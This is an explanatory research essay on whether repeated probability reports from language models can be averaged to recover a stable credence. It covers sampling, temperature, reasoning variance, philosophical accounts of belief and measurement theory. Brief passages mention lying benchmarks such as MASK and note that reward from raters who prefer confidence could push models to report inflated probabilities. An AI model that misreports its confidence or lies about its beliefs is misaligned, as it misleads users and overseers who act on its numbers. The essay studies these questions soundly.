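# Recovering Stable Credences from Repeated Probability Reports of Language Models

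## Why a model gives different probabilities for the same question

A large language model asked for the probability that a bill will pass, or that a patient has kidney disease, often gives a different number when asked again. Each answer is a *report*. The reports might scatter around a single *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a believer holds a proposition to be true. In that case, the obvious way to estimate the credence is to ask several times and average the reports. But the reports might instead reflect something else, such as a habit of writing "70%" after questions of a certain kind, and averaging them would then give a precise measurement of that habit rather than of a credence.

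Much existing work assumes that a model's stated probabilities are meaningful. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so a test for lying needs a separate record of the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that MASK, a 2025 benchmark for lying by AI systems, assumes models have beliefs that a tester can elicit. Any published finding about what a model believes relies on the same assumption. Forecasting systems also pass stated probabilities on to people who act on them. One of Smolin and Wilder's test cases is whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. If the rule is to screen whenever the probability exceeds 0.20, the patient would not be screened after a report of 0.18 but would be after a repeat of 0.24.

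*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) collects cases in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", or changed their moral judgments when a label changed from "Case 1" to "(A)". Lin calls such results "measurement phantoms", meaning artefacts of the questionnaire that are mistaken for properties of the model.

### How a number comes out

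Models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing by the total so that the results sum to 1. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, trace this process for a question about how confident the model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The first draw gives "99" and the next gives "%", so the report is 99%. If the first draw had given "95", the report would have been 95%, even though the scores for that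 draw were the same.

Temperature is a setting by which the software divides every token's score before converting the scores to probabilities. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, works this out for four tokens, each a customer-service command, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If the tokens were instead the reports 70%, 60%, 80% and 30%, the same arithmetic would give the chance of a user seeing each report.

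| Temperature | "70%" | "60%" | "80%" | "30%" | Average of many reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 69.5% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 68.6% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 66.4% |

The scores are the same in every row, but the average falls by three points from the top row to the bottom. The average therefore depends on how the model is asked, including the temperature. The *mean report* is the value the average converges to when the way of asking stays fixed. Whether temperature also distorts the signs of an underlying credence is a separate dispute. Other settings also shift the average by excluding unlikely tokens from sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

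Reports can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the top token instead of sampling at random. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and a server may change that order depending on which other users' requests are in the same batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit of a score can then change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first, and the texts diverge from that token on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, with random sampling turned off, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9% between runs at a 16-bit level of precision. At 32 bits, which rounds much more finely, the variation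 nearly disappeared.

Leading models now also write out reasoning before they answer, and the user sees a summary of it or nothing. This reasoning is sampled token by token like the rest of the output, but it is much longer. One run may focus on the bill's sponsors and another on the parliamentary calendar, so the two can reach different probabilities. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect by sampling several reasoning texts for the same case and then asking for a probability several times after each. Differences between reasoning texts accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities. The amount of reasoning can also vary. In the adaptive mode described in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the model determines on each request whether to reason and for how long.

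Always-on reasoning has also taken some tools away from outside researchers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and token-probability parameters from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses it. Smaller models in the family can still run without it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 also has always-on reasoning, and a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. Outside researchers can only measure how sure a model like GPT-6 Astra is by asking it repeatedly.

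### Three readings of confidence

Researchers read confidence off a model in three main ways, and Keeling and Street illustrate all of them with the Fincher example:

- Request a number. The model outputs "75%", and that is the report.
- Count answers. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 separate runs of "Who directed Fight Club?", the *answer frequency* is 0.95.
- Look at the output layer. After a prompt that asks whether the claim about Fincher is true or false, the model might assign 0.75 to the token "True". That is a *token probability*, and it exists before any lottery takes place.

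Answer frequency, token probability and reported probability can differ even when the model's credence is fixed. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and always answers yes-or-no questions with the likelier answer. Over a hundred runs it answers "yes" every time, so its answer frequency is 1. A model with credence 0.95 would give the same hundred answers, so answer frequency doesn't distinguish the two credences. If the answer is a single token sampled at temperature 1, with no reasoning and no barred tokens, the token probability of "yes" is also 1, because the answer frequency converges on it. Of the three measures, only the reported probability could be 0.6.

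*CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, finds that repeated runs at temperature 1 concentrate on a single response in tasks where people's answers vary. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same items. One of the models tested was the small Gemma 3 4B, and the gap may well be narrower in stronger models.

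Nobody has settled which measure of a model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three earlier comparisons that disagree. One found reports better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third found agreement among repeated answers better than reports. The paper itself finds that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

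Some methods blur the distinction between stated confidence and token probabilities by combining them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops the model just before the first decimal digit of its stated confidence and averages over all ten possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities. If the weights are 0.6 on the digit 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 9, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.80. This approximates the mean of repeated reports without asking repeatedly, but only for the one reasoning text that preceded the digit. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes four signals instead of three, because it separates a stated percentage from a verbal hedge such as "probably".

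The proposition can be ambiguous too. Many experiments ask how confident a model is that its own answer is right, which is a different question from how probable an event is. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the confidence question. Before any reasoning, the model estimates the chance that it will solve the problem, and afterwards it estimates the chance that the particular answer it gave is correct. The two numbers can differ without either being a mistake.

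### Three things an average might estimate

Here are ten reports, all invented, from ten runs of one prompt about whether a bill will pass this year:

0.70, 0.75, 0.70, 0.72, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.68, 0.80, 0.75

Their average, 0.72, is a good estimate of the mean report. The reports vary so little that the average of thousands of runs would probably be within about three percentage points of it.

The ten reports do not show which credence guides the model's behaviour or what the correct probability is. The credence is 0.60, because when the same model has to bet, it pays at most 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes, and its other decisions about the bill also fit 0.60. The correct probability is 0.45, because 45 in 100 bills in this position, with similar evidence, pass. The mean report of 0.72 is therefore 0.12 above the credence and 0.27 above the correct probability.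 A million more runs would settle the third decimal of the mean but leave both gaps about the same. Other wordings of the question might shrink a gap somewhat. The error that remains after averaging over both runs and wordings is called *persistent error*.

The credence is the hardest of the three targets to work with because nobody can look it up. Smolin and Wilder treat it as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a statistician infers from the responses it supposedly produces. They use 16 outputs for each case, most of them decisions. A given model may have no credence at all, in which case the mean of the ten reports does not estimate one.

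A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers from two models and sampled three more answers to each question. For four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model, and two of eight by a Sonnet model, all three new answers supported the mistake. One of the errors concerned the historical origin of the ambulance. The agreement there is decent evidence of what the model will say next time, but no evidence that the answer is correct.

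*Calibration* is the usual way to test probabilities against outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they give a probability of 80% happen. *Coherence* is agreement with the rules of probability, and a researcher can check it without waiting for any outcome. The reports for "the bill passes" and "the bill does not pass" should add up to 1. Reports of 0.72 and 0.28 do, but in the invented case they are still far too favourable to the bill. Calibration does not reveal a credence either, because a model could achieve it by imitating the way a calibrated person talks. Keeling and Street take this possibility from earlier work on teaching models to express uncertainty.

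Both kinds of test often use *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), in place of the probability p. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.99 has 4.6. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum, and the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is more than six times as large in log-odds as the step from 0.5 to 0.59.

### Where the variation enters

Two requests for the same probability can differ in five respects.

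- The run. The prompt is identical and the context is fresh, so only the lottery and the rounding differ. The resulting scatter is *run-to-run noise*.

- The reasoning path. Strictly this is part of the run, but a researcher with enough access can separate it by holding one reasoning text fixed and asking several times after it.

- The wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* held a model's answers fixed and asked for confidence in them with equivalent prompts. The confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 for no other reason. Scatter of this sort is *wording noise*.

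- The response scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses prompts that differ only in whether the answer should lie between 0.0 and 1.0, between 0% and 100%, or between 0 and 10. Words are another option: *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The format of the request can matter a great deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 had a correlation of just 0.126 with confidence under a second prompt format. The paper concludes that stated confidence is not a stable property of the model. That may be too quick, since a correlation also collapses when nearly all the reports sit at one end of a scale.

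- The surrounding conversation. Earlier messages, retrieved documents, stored memories and hidden instructions all enter the text that the model continues. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when these change, nobody has really repeated the request, even if the visible question is the same.

Sending the same prompt many times averages over the run and the reasoning path, but not over the other three sources of variation. Not all of the variation is error. The probability should change if the conversation contains a new poll on the bill, for example.

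## Philosophical arguments about reports and underlying credences

Averaging reports can only recover a credence if the model has one and its reports depend on it. Keeling and Street examine both conditions and defend three claims:

- Semantic: when researchers write that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally.
- Metaphysical: it is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
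- Epistemic: even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them. In that case, most statements about how confident a model is could be false.

The semantic claim comes first because a non-literal reading would make the other two irrelevant. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about film directors and logical validity, which aren't claims about which token comes next, so "75% confident" doesn't seem to be shorthand for a token probability. Another non-literal reading is that it means only that someone can extract a useful, calibrated number from the model. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want honest models, which report their own state accurately, and that this goal assumes there is a state to report. This seems right about research on honesty, but a company that uses a model to forecast sales needs only the useful number, and Keeling and Street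 allow that some researchers may speak non-literally.

The arguments about whether models have credences don't rely on the models' own testimony, because models learn to imitate human writing and would produce sentences like "I'm 75% sure" with or without credences. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains how even novel machine text could inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. If so, "75%" could be meaningful without the model believing anything, just as a sentence in a library book is meaningful without the library believing it.

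A more promising argument appeals to what models can do. Some models can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, and degrees of confidence about the layout might explain this ability. Keeling and Street consider this argument too quick, because statistical patterns in language might also explain the ability. They give more weight to probes, small networks that researchers train to read a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model's internal states carry that information. But probes could also do this by reading desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing rather than a degree of confidence.

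### From one report to many

If a model has a credence of 0.75, it may still report 70% or 80% because its output tokens are sampled at random. Keeling and Street conclude that a report cannot *directly* indicate a credence, meaning that having credence c is not equivalent to reporting c. This rules out only the strictest link between the two. A bathroom scale that is sometimes half a kilo off doesn't directly indicate weight in this sense either, but a single reading from it is still informative.

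Many reports might be better evidence of a model's credence than a single report. If 95% is the most common answer in 100 runs and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, Keeling and Street find it plausible to infer a credence of around 0.95. They think people are similar, in that someone with a fixed credence may state a slightly different number each time.

They then raise two objections to their own proposal. First, the user chooses the temperature, which changes how often the model gives each answer, whereas a credence would presumably lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. Second, the user chooses the sampling method, and top-p sampling with p near 0 almost guarantees consistent answers, whatever the model's credence.

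How much this matters depends on which summary of the distribution the researcher uses. Dividing every score by the same temperature never changes their order, and top-p and top-k always keep the top-scoring token. So if the whole report is one token and no reasoning comes before it, the most common report is the same under every setting. In the earlier temperature example, it stayed at 70% while the average moved. Answer frequencies are more sensitive to temperature. A "yes" with probability 0.60 at temperature 1 has probability 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. If the model reasons before answering, even the most common report can change, because temperature affects which reasoning the model writes.

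Keeling and Street answer by proposing settings that are not arbitrary, namely the temperature used in training, typically 1, and top-p with p = 1, which excludes no token. Together these settings reproduce the distribution the model learned.

Their remaining objection is that nobody has given a reason why the learned distribution should contain the credence. Some mechanism would have to make a model with credence 0.95 put most of its probability on reports near 95%, and make those reports shift when the credence does. Keeling and Street allow that such a mechanism may exist, and experiments on model internals, covered later, have looked for it.

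### Temperature 1 after reinforcement learning

The argument for temperature 1 is based on how models learn from text. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token of existing documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. If 60% of documents with a certain beginning continue with "yes", the best prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The output probabilities at temperature 1 are therefore the model's estimate of how the text continues.

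Developers then train most models further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a reward. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) write in *Are Language Models Rational?* that when the reward comes from human feedback, the next-token probabilities move from those learned from text to those that lead to a higher reward.

A model's probability of answering "yes" can differ greatly from its credence in the statement. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in a statement and earns one point for a correct yes-or-no answer. Answering "yes" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while answering "yes" every time earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, though the credence is still 0.6. Smolin and Wilder sampled at temperature 1 and found that stronger models came closer to this pattern, nearly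 always choosing one action when their inferred belief was above a threshold and the other when it was below. Their experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning was the cause.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained probabilities, which stops "yes" from going all the way to 1. When the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the best-scoring model has

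log-odds of "yes" = pre-trained log-odds + (2c − 1)/β,

where c is the credence. If c and the pre-trained probability are both 0.6, a β of 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 and a β of 0.1 gives it 0.92. So the developer's choice of β distorts the answer frequency much as the user's choice of temperature did, and sampling at temperature 1 doesn't undo it.

Temperature 1 may still be non-arbitrary in a weak sense if the developer also used it to sample answers during reinforcement learning. But Keeling and Street trust it because it gives the model's own estimates of what comes next, and that reason no longer holds.

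Stated probabilities could reflect credences better than yes-or-no answers do. Training could reward a model for low Brier scores, where the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a model with credence 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.33 if it reports 0.9. Reporting its credence earns the most reward on average, and enough of this training would make its reports cluster around 0.6 at any ordinary temperature. This could be the missing mechanism. But if human raters supply the reward and prefer confident answers, the reports could cluster just as tightly around 0.95, and a researcher who sees only the cluster can't tell which kind of training produced it.

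### Token probabilities and the assent ratio

Reading token probabilities directly avoids the lottery. The difficulty is that those probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. Keeling and Street therefore look for a "bridge principle" that turns one into the other. Here is an invented set of probabilities for the first token after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

| Token | Probability |
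|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Sure", "absolutely" and the like | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| Other denials | 0.05 |
| "Probably", "perhaps", "unsure" | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.02 |

The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes", 0.60, as the credence. It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. The additive principle adds their probabilities, which gives 0.70. But the probabilities of assent and dissent then sum to 0.90 instead of 1, since some probability goes to tokens like "triangle". The normalised principle divides the probability of assent by that sum, which gives 0.70/0.90 = 0.78.

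Keeling and Street reject this principle too. If "yes" counts because of its meaning, there is no good reason to exclude "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. It is also unclear how to include them, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, and its token probability is a second number on a different scale.

Another problem is that token probabilities can differ between "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", and the choice between these wordings is arbitrary. In a footnote, Keeling and Street consider asking the question repeatedly in several wordings, but they want an independent reason to think the result would track the credence.

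Hofweber and colleagues defend the very formula that Keeling and Street reject. They define a model's credence in p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that p?", including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for dissent. They have a reason for leaving out hedges. "I am quite sure that p" amounts to "p, and I am quite sure of it", and only the first half is assent. If the second half helped to define the credence, it would be hard to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty fit its credence. This is a better reason than Keeling and Street allow for, but it has odd results. A model that puts 90% of its probability on "unsure", 9% on "yes" and 1% on "no" gets a credence of 0.9, although it nearly always answers that it is unsure.

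Hofweber and colleagues' account of belief creates a bigger difficulty, because it leads them to conclude that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs. On their account, a belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. Rewarding truthfulness in training, connecting the model to the world through a camera, or pre-training it on text selected for its truth may change this.

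This leaves little room for reading an ordinary chatbot's credences from its token probabilities. The training that may give chatbots beliefs also moves their token probabilities towards whatever earns reward. Under the yes-or-no reward above, the assent ratio approaches 1 even for a model that would pay only 60 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if it wins. If Hofweber and colleagues insist that the credence is this ratio, then the credence is a poor guide to what the model does. They also acknowledge that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that can lie.

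### Three accounts of what a credence is

Whether 0.72 or 0.60 is the credence in the invented case of the bill depends partly on what credences are.

Mentalists hold that a credence is a real psychological state which, together with the agent's desires, causes behaviour. On this account, recovering a model's credence means finding a state inside the model that plays this causal role and showing that the reports measure it. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models must be mentalists, because they hope to learn about the model's processing. A computation would count as a credence if it played the same role in the model that credences play in a person, so the state need not be biological.

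Behaviourists treat credences as a way of summarising preferences. The classic result is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage about an agent who ranks acts whose outcomes depend on how the world turns out. If the rankings satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of credences and with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. To recover the credence in the bill, a behaviourist would offer the model tickets at various prices and look for the price at which it is indifferent. Stated probabilities, however many were collected, would not count as evidence of the credence unless the model had something at stake in stating them.

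Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they take the resulting beliefs to be genuine. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and notes that it covers both verbal and nonverbal behaviour. A model's reports are therefore evidence of its beliefs, alongside everything else it does. If a credence of 0.60 predicts the model's bets and other decisions, and adding about 0.12 to it predicts the number the model reports when asked, then on this view the model's credence is 0.60.

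An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together. A model that refuses a bet may think the event unlikely, or it may dislike gambling. Goldstein and Lederman, as described in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), assume that a chatbot generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that it also pursues goals given in the prompt. Under a different assumption about desires, the same choices can imply a different credence.

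In their experiment, Smolin and Wilder infer one number per case from many kinds of output, which is close to an interpretationist test. They concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. A mentalist might take this view, since two systems could behave alike for different internal reasons.

Some philosophers ask for evidence of both internal representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine the two separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions for attributing beliefs, proposed by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, and use means that the representation guides what the model does. Neither a single verbal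 report nor an average of reports is enough to establish any of these conditions, though the average is a better summary of the model's reporting behaviour.

### Whose credence it is

So far "the model" has stood for the believer. But one set of weights runs thousands of conversations at once, and Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates:

- The model, meaning the architecture and weights.
- A physical instance, meaning the hardware that runs it.
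- A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread, meaning a conversation as a whole, even if the service switches models partway through.
- A persona, meaning a stable character with its own beliefs and values, either within one conversation or across all of them.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours threads as the things we talk to, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them rather than full beliefs. He rejects the model partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, since one chip may serve many conversations and one conversation may move between data centres.

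Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread as the candidate believer. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads or writes and uses them to process later tokens. These results can carry belief-like states through a conversation. A different model can't use them and has to compute its own from the transcript, so switching models probably introduces a new believer. When the same model recomputes the results on another server, it produces nearly the same states.

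What an average report measures depends heavily on whether the believer is the model or the virtual instance. If it is the model, 100 runs in fresh contexts are 100 measurements of one believer. If it is the virtual instance, they are more like a poll of 100 people who have the same upbringing and have each thought about the question separately, and the mean report describes that population. To measure one instance, a researcher would fix the conversation, including any reasoning text, and sample many answers from that point, which amounts to questioning near-identical copies. Smolin and Wilder's result that about half the variance is associated with differences in the reasoning text gives some support to the comparison with a poll. But responses from one reasoning path often helped predict responses from another, so the instances have a good deal in common.

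Personas complicate this further. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the outputs of Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, had drifted into claims of being conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine". They then edited the stored results from its earlier turns, shifting them towards the ordinary assistant character, and all ten answers became "language model". Either set of answers, taken alone, would suggest a stable belief. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true from false claims depends on the active persona. Roles may have a shallower effect. In another study they describe, prompting a model to play a historical figure left its representations of truth largely intact. A system prompt such as "You are a cautious analyst" might therefore change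 the reported probabilities without changing the underlying credence.

Treating a persona as one believer across all conversations has its own problem. If two users credibly tell two instances about incompatible events, the persona believes both a claim and its negation. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this defeats the view, since a person can believe different things at different times. But averaging can still give a misleading result. If the credence is 0.9 in one conversation and 0.1 in the other, the mean is 0.5, which neither instance holds.

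### A range, or a disposition that varies with context

A model may also have no single credence to recover. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested three models in three ways: by asking for a confidence score, by asking for fair betting odds, and by telling the model to think again and seeing whether it kept its answer. On 187 questions about causation, Mistral Large 2 gave 86% of its answers a score of 95 or more. It kept only 13% of them when told only to think again carefully, but 98% when the request came after the confidence question and explained that double-checking was routine. GPT-4-turbo gave 78% of its answers a score of 95 or more, but never offered better than even odds on them. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

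The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Changing an answer on request may reflect obedience, and the models, which date from 2024, seem to have understood "odds" in different ways. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number per case predicted the outputs of much stronger models well, and that using two did not detectably improve the predictions. This is decent evidence that the stronger models' states of mind are not hopelessly scattered, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions.

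A credence could still be a range. Someone with little evidence about the bill might regard any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 as equally reasonable. Savage's theorem yields a single probability only if the agent can rank every pair of acts, which this person can't do. Reports scattered between 0.5 and 0.7 fit both a range and a precise credence of 0.6 with noise, so repeated reports do not settle which the agent has. Bets could help distinguish the two. At a price of 60 cents, an agent with a noisy credence of 0.6 would sometimes buy the ticket and sometimes sell it, while an agent with a range might consistently decline to do either. For the second agent, the precision of a mean report of 0.60 would come only from the researcher's averaging.

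The credence might instead vary with context. A model might report 0.8 when a question sounds medical and 0.6 when the same question sounds legal, and act on the number it reports. Averaging over wordings then gives 0.70 if the researcher writes half the prompts in each style, and 0.76 if four in five sound medical. More runs make either average more precise but don't remove the difference, which comes from the researcher's choice of prompts. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's answers also shift with framing, so such shifts don't prove that a model lacks beliefs. A researcher could still report a credence for each kind of context and test whether it predicts what the model does in that context.

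## Measurement models and what an average converges to

The simplest model of a noisy probability report is

report = credence + error.

If the errors average zero and are independent across runs, the average of n reports approaches the credence as n grows. Its typical distance from the credence is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of single reports divided by √n. The ten reports about the bill have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of 4.3/√10 ≈ 1.4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and a thousand runs would reduce it to about 0.14 points.

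In that example, though, the reports averaged about 0.12 above the credence, and more runs would not close the gap.

### True scores

The idea of splitting a score into truth and error comes from exam marking. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested treating the average judgment of competent critics as the true judgment of an essay, and each critic's departure from it as an error. Psychologists later built classical test theory on this idea, treating every test score as the sum of a true score and an error. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* defines the true score as the average over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement.

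This definition guarantees that the errors average zero for any procedure that produces numbers. If a model asked to "name a number between 0 and 100" answers 47 on average, its true score is 47, even though there is no opinion for the score to measure. For the bill, the true score is the mean report, 0.72. Equating the true score with the credence requires a further assumption, which no number of runs can test.

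Repeating a measurement on a person is hard because people remember their earlier answers. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined erasing the memory of a Mr Brown after every answer. Starting a fresh context does this for a language model. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that models, unlike people, can give independent answers to the same question. A researcher can therefore estimate the mean report as precisely as the budget allows. Majority voting also reduces the scatter but, as Wang notes, it changes the mean, just as lowering the temperature does.

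Classical theory also defines reliability as the share of variance that reflects real differences between the things measured. Suppose mean reports have a standard deviation of 20 points across many events, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. A single report has a reliability of 400/(400 + 36) = 0.92, and an average of five has a reliability of 400/(400 + 36/5) = 0.98. If the model added 5 points to every report, neither figure would change, because adding a constant doesn't affect the variance. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that scores from psychological tests on language models can likewise be reproducible but invalid.

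Low reliability matters because noise hides real relationships. A measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Lin calculates that with a reliability of 0.40, the correlation can't exceed 0.63, even if the other quantity contains no error. A researcher who finds that single reports predict a model's bets poorly should therefore average several reports per question before concluding that the reports and the bets are unrelated.

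### Separating wording noise from run-to-run noise

Classical theory puts all error into one term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, gives each source of error its own variance. For a single question put to a single model, this gives

report = credence + persistent error + wording error + run error.

The wording error is the same in every run of a given wording, and the run error is new each time. With W wordings and R runs of each, the random part of the average has variance

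wording variance / W + run variance / (W × R).

Suppose wording noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, run-to-run noise has one of 6, and the persistent error is 5. Here are three ways to spend fifty requests:

| Design | Random error, in points | Persistent error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 50 runs | √(64 + 36/50) = 8.0 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 wordings, 5 runs each | √(64/10 + 36/50) = 2.7 | 5 | 5.7 |
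| 50 wordings, 1 run each | √(64/50 + 36/50) = 1.4 | 5 | 5.2 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Spreading the requests over more wordings removes most of the random error, but the persistent error stays at 5 in every row.

A researcher who uses the first design will also greatly overestimate its precision. The fifty reports differ only through run-to-run noise, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 6/√50 = 0.85 points, but the true standard error is 8.0. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the persistent error would contain the average over all wordings less often as runs are added: 47% of the time after five runs, 16% after fifty, and 5% after five hundred. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern when language models graded other models' answers.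 As the number of graded items grew, ordinary intervals contained the right value less often, because the variance due to the choice of prompt and grading model did not shrink.

A pilot study can estimate the two variances. With five runs of each wording, the researcher calculates the variance among runs within each wording and averages the results, which gives about 36. The variance among the wordings' averages should be about 64 + 36/5 = 71.2, since each average still contains run-to-run noise. Subtracting 36/5 = 7.2 leaves 64 as the variance due to wording. The third design in the table can't separate the two sources, but its ordinary standard error is still correct. Single reports have a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10, so the standard error is 10/√50, or about 1.4.

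A few wordings give only a rough estimate of wording noise. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates three models rating 120 requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the instructions and five repeats of each rating. The estimated variance between wordings is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases.

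In the same simulation, repetition can improve reliability only slightly. Runs of a single setup agree closely, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. When the choice of wording and model also counts as a source of error, the reliability of one rating falls to 0.74, and five runs raise it only to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models reach 0.88.

However, someone who wants one model's credence shouldn't average over models, because another model's opinion is not a measurement of that credence. With the model held fixed, Kishore's variances imply a reliability of 0.84 for one rating, 0.90 for the average of five runs of one wording, and 0.96 for the average of four wordings run once each. These figures describe how well the ratings rank the learners' requests. An error that raises every rating equally doesn't lower them, but it would bias an estimate of a credence.

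Kishore also biased the simulated models toward longer texts, adding 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of text length. The combined ratings still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. Kishore found the bias only by testing specifically for an effect of length. Because longer texts got higher scores in every run and with every wording, the reliability formula counted part of the bias as real differences between texts.

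How much wording matters varies by task. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and wording accounted for less than 0.5%. But that result was a mean over 141 items, so a wording that raised some ratings and lowered others would have little effect on it. The same wording could still shift the report about a single bill by many points.

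The researcher also has to decide which wordings count as the same question. "Will parliament pass the bill?" and "Will the bill become law?" are different questions if a president can veto the bill, so averaging over both would mix two credences. But near-identical paraphrases make wording noise look smaller than it is. Messing requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and level of reasoning.

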